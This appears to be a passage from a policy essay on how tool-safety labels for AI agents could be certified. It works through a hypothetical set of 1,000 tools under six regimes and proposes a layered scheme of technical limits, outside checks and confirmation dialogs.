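Technical limits on a tool remove the need to decide whose label to believe. Bühler and colleagues built a system in which the manifest that sets these limits ships with the server, so different hosts can reuse it. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* tells companies to deny by default any new capabilities that come with an update. But many remote services offer no suitable limit.

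### A thousand tools under six regimes

Suppose an agent calls each of 1,000 tools once, and 200 of the tools are destructive, close to the 21% that Yao and colleagues found in repositories they listed in full. Tool authors have marked 20 of the destructive tools and 400 of the 800 harmless ones as safe. Under every regime, the host shows the user a confirmation dialog before calling any tool that hasn't qualified to skip it. The user doesn't want any of the destructive calls, and we assume for now that the user refuses each one that comes up in a dialog.

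| Regime | Tools checked | Destructive tools wrongly passed | Cost per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | None | All those marked safe | $0 |
| Host | All 420 marked safe | 30% | $20 |
| Hired certifier | 220 of those marked safe | 65% | $100 |
| Assigned certifier | All 420 marked safe | 10% | $120 |
| Public authority | All 1,000 | 5% | $100 |
| Technical limits | 210 of those marked safe | 10% | $10 |

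The error rates for private certifiers roughly follow results from Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants passed about two-thirds of the readings over the limit, and assigned auditors passed about an eighth. The assigned certifier's $120 includes repeat checks on a fifth of the tools. The 30% for hosts is a guess, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the figure it should be based on. The authority's rate is lower because it applies to all 200 destructive tools, most of which are as easy to recognise as `delete_file`. Every assessor also refuses 5% of the harmless tools it checks.

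Two of the regimes, paid certification and limits, cover only some of the tools marked safe. Half the tool authors with truthful labels decline to pay a certifier, while all 20 with false labels pay. This pattern is modelled on a website seal that untrustworthy sites were about twice as likely as other sites to carry. Limits can cover half the tools, and one limit in ten is too loose. All the costs are invented.

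| Regime | Destructive calls without approval | Needless dialogs | Cost of the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 20 | 400 | $0 |
| Host | 6 | 420 | $8,400 |
| Hired certifier | 13 | 610 | $22,000 |
| Assigned certifier | 2 | 420 | $50,400 |
| Public authority | 10 | 40 | $100,000 |
| Technical limits | 1 | 600 | $2,100 |

Without confirmation dialogs, all 200 destructive calls would go through, so even plain self-declaration prevents nine-tenths of the damage if hosts follow the cautious defaults. Hiring a certifier does worse than certification by the host on every measure here, and it leads to more unnecessary dialogs because some honest tool authors won't pay for certification.

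The limits let only one call through because a false label no longer helps the tool. Ten of the 20 mislabelled tools run under a limit without a dialog, and nine of those fail when they try to delete something. The other ten have no limit, so the host shows a dialog.

The authority makes ten mistakes because it classifies every tool, including destructive ones whose authors never claimed they were safe. But it also labels the 400 harmless tools their authors left unmarked, which removes nearly all the needless dialogs. If a backlog meant the authority had reached only half the tools, users would face 420 needless dialogs, the same number as with assigned certifiers.

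### The assumption that changes the ranking

The table above assumes that users read every dialog. Suppose instead that they approve 15% of dialogs without reading them when most dialogs are unnecessary, and 5% when most concern a real danger. The lower rate applies only under the public authority, where more than four in five dialogs are about destructive tools, compared with a third or less under the other regimes.

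| Regime | Original assumptions | 60 false labels instead of 20 | Users approve some dialogs unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 20 | 60 | 47 |
| Host | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Hired certifier | 13 | 39 | 41 |
| Assigned certifier | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Public authority | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Technical limits | 1 | 3 | 30 |

With inattentive users, the authority moves from fourth place to first, and the differences between the other regimes shrink. The 15% isn't extreme, since about a third of the people in Yan's experiment allowed an action that went beyond the agent's task. But nobody has measured how the rate changes with the number of dialogs, so the last column shows only that the ranking could reverse.

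An increase in false labels changes the ranking less. If false labels tripled because tool authors had learned that a safe label removes dialogs, the authority would rank above the host, but limits and assigned certifiers would still rank above both.

The authority's advantage comes from labelling the harmless tools. A directory can get much the same result without one by refusing unlabelled tools, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But this also pushes developers of destructive tools to label them, and some will choose the wrong label.

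Changes after approval hurt every regime except technical limits. Suppose ten of the truthfully labelled tools later start deleting data and keep their old labels. The count for assigned certifiers then rises from 2 to about 12 unless someone tests the tools again. If a certifier re-tests a random share *a* of approved tools each month and detects a false label with probability *c*, the average wait for detection is

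1 / (*a* × *c*) months

With *c* at 90%, re-testing 5% of the tools each month would take an average of 22 months to catch a false label. Re-testing 20% a month cuts that to between five and six months, but at $100 per re-test it would cost about $92,000 a year, nearly twice as much as the first round of checks. Random re-tests are a slow way to protect users from a particular tool, but they are better for estimating how many labels are false and for deterring authors from mislabeling their tools.

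### Evidence only for claims that remove a check

A layered regime can use cheap methods for most tools and save the expensive ones for claims that could do harm. It would have five rules:

1. A host accepts any label that adds caution on the author's word, and treats a missing label as a warning.
2. A label that would remove a dialog counts only with evidence, either a technical limit that makes it true or an outside check of the code.
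3. The approval applies to one version of the code or one set of limits, and lapses when that changes.
4. A tool that can't meet the second and third rules keeps its dialog.
5. The directory re-tests approved tools at random, collects incident reports, publishes its error rates and removes authors who repeatedly mislabel their tools.

The first two rules require proof for `destructiveHint: false` but not for `destructiveHint: true`. The Model Context Protocol blog comes close to this approach with its test of whether each proposed label is useful without trust. A false warning also does harm, because it adds to the dialogs that users stop reading. But the label's author loses users over it, and so has a reason to fix it even without an inspector.

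Requiring evidence first also guards against the free-tool author from the incentive formula, who has little to lose from being caught. The same rule can apply to updates, so that a more cautious label takes effect immediately but a less cautious one takes effect only after evidence is provided.

The directory or a common fund would assign and pay the assessor for the outside checks, as in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues. Hosts have a reason to contribute, since approved labels make their products less annoying to use. An assessor who can't see a remote server's code would report insufficient evidence, and the host would keep showing the dialog for that tool.

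Incident reports would depend on the host's log of each call to identify the tool responsible. The directory could then block that version of the tool while it investigates.

### The layered regime on the same thousand tools

The directory now requires a label for every tool. Suppose developers mark 700 harmless tools safe and, out of caution, put a warning on the other 100. Suppose also that the pressure to declare something doubles the number of destructive tools marked safe, to 40. Limits can again cover half of the tools marked safe. Another 20% have a fixed code version that an assigned certifier can check. The remaining 30% are remote tools that limits can't cover and that have no fixed version to check. Error rates and costs are the same as before.

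| Tools | Harmless | Destructive | Treatment | Destructive calls without approval | Needless dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked safe, limit available | 350 | 20 | Limit, no dialog | 2 | 0 |
| Marked safe, fixed version | 140 | 8 | Outside check | 1 | 7 |
| Marked safe, neither | 210 | 12 | Dialog stays | 0 | 210 |
| Marked with a warning | 100 | 160 | Dialog stays | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | | 3 | 317 |

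With the same labels, self-declaration alone would let 40 destructive calls through and show 100 needless dialogs. The layered regime stops 37 of those calls but adds 217 dialogs. Its limits and first checks cost about $21,500, less than half the cost of sending every safe label to an assigned certifier in the earlier example.

It also handles changes to tools better. If a limited tool starts trying to delete data, the attempt will usually fail. Approval does not carry over to a new code version, and the remaining remote tools still show their dialogs.

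It still depends on users reading the dialogs. If they approve 15% of them unread, the destructive calls that go through rise from 3 to about 30, which is no better than with technical limits alone. Two-thirds of the needless dialogs come from harmless remote tools that nobody can pin to a version or put under a limit. If the services behind those tools offered read-only credentials, the limits could cover the tools too. Needless dialogs would then fall to 107, though about one more destructive call would go through. That would help more than hiring additional assessors, and it depends more on companies such as email and calendar providers than on any certifier.

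The directory could also drop the outside checks and rely on limits alone. In the example, the checks cost almost $18,000 and remove needless dialogs from 133 harmless tools, or about $134 per tool. That is worth spending on a tool with a million users but not on one with ten, so the directory should probably offer outside checks to widely used tools first. Popularity is a bad guide to danger, but here it only affects which tools can skip the dialog, and unchecked tools keep it as the cautious default.

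Re-testing 5% of the approved tools each month would mean about 300 tests a year, which would cost $30,000 at $100 per test. If none of the 300 tests finds a tool that can delete data without a dialog, probably fewer than 1% of approved tools can. A directory could publish that figure so that users could compare it with other directories' figures.

### The case against it

Small developers would bear some of the burden even if they never paid a fee. At $120 a tool, an outside check costs $960 for a server with eight tools, the median in Afsar's sample, and a volunteer who publishes a new version every month would need twelve checks a year. A common fund can pay, but its managers will eventually question spending over $11,000 a year on one free server. Without approval, the volunteer's tools would still work but would interrupt users more often than a commercial rival's, which may be enough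 to end a small project.

Making limits the normal route would partly help, since they stay valid after an update that needs no new access. The directory could also skip a new check when the code a tool uses hasn't changed. Neither measure helps a small remote service that can't offer restricted credentials.

Capacity is a problem mainly because software changes. Suppose one assessor can examine four packages a day for 220 days a year. Checking the 7,258 active JavaScript packages that Afsar sampled from would take a little over eight person-years. If every package released a new version each month, checking every release would take about 99 people working full time. Most packages don't change that often, and limits would cover many of them, but this count covers only one programming language. Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified evaluators are already few and overlap heavily with the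 staff of the AI companies. AI reviewers could do much of the routine work, though someone would have to measure their errors on the four hints first.

Gatekeeping by large hosts is harder to prevent. A host that decides which evidence counts can favour its partners, set conditions that only big companies can meet, or approve its own tools quickly. In Metere's design, each host keeps its own list of trusted signers, so one host may reject a certificate that another accepts. A developer would then need several approvals for the same code. A shared list of assessors, run by a body independent of the hosts, would reduce this problem. Publishing reasons for refusals and allowing outside appeals would also help. No law requires hosts to accept such a body, and the largest hosts have the least need for one.

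The layered regime could also make users too confident, because tools that each pass every check, such as `search_emails` and a web fetcher, can still leak data when used together. The host would need a separate rule for such combinations. Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing a statement of each assessment's scope and limits, but few users would read one before installing a calendar tool. A host could reduce overconfidence by showing no "approved" badge and using the approval only to decide when to ask the user for permission.
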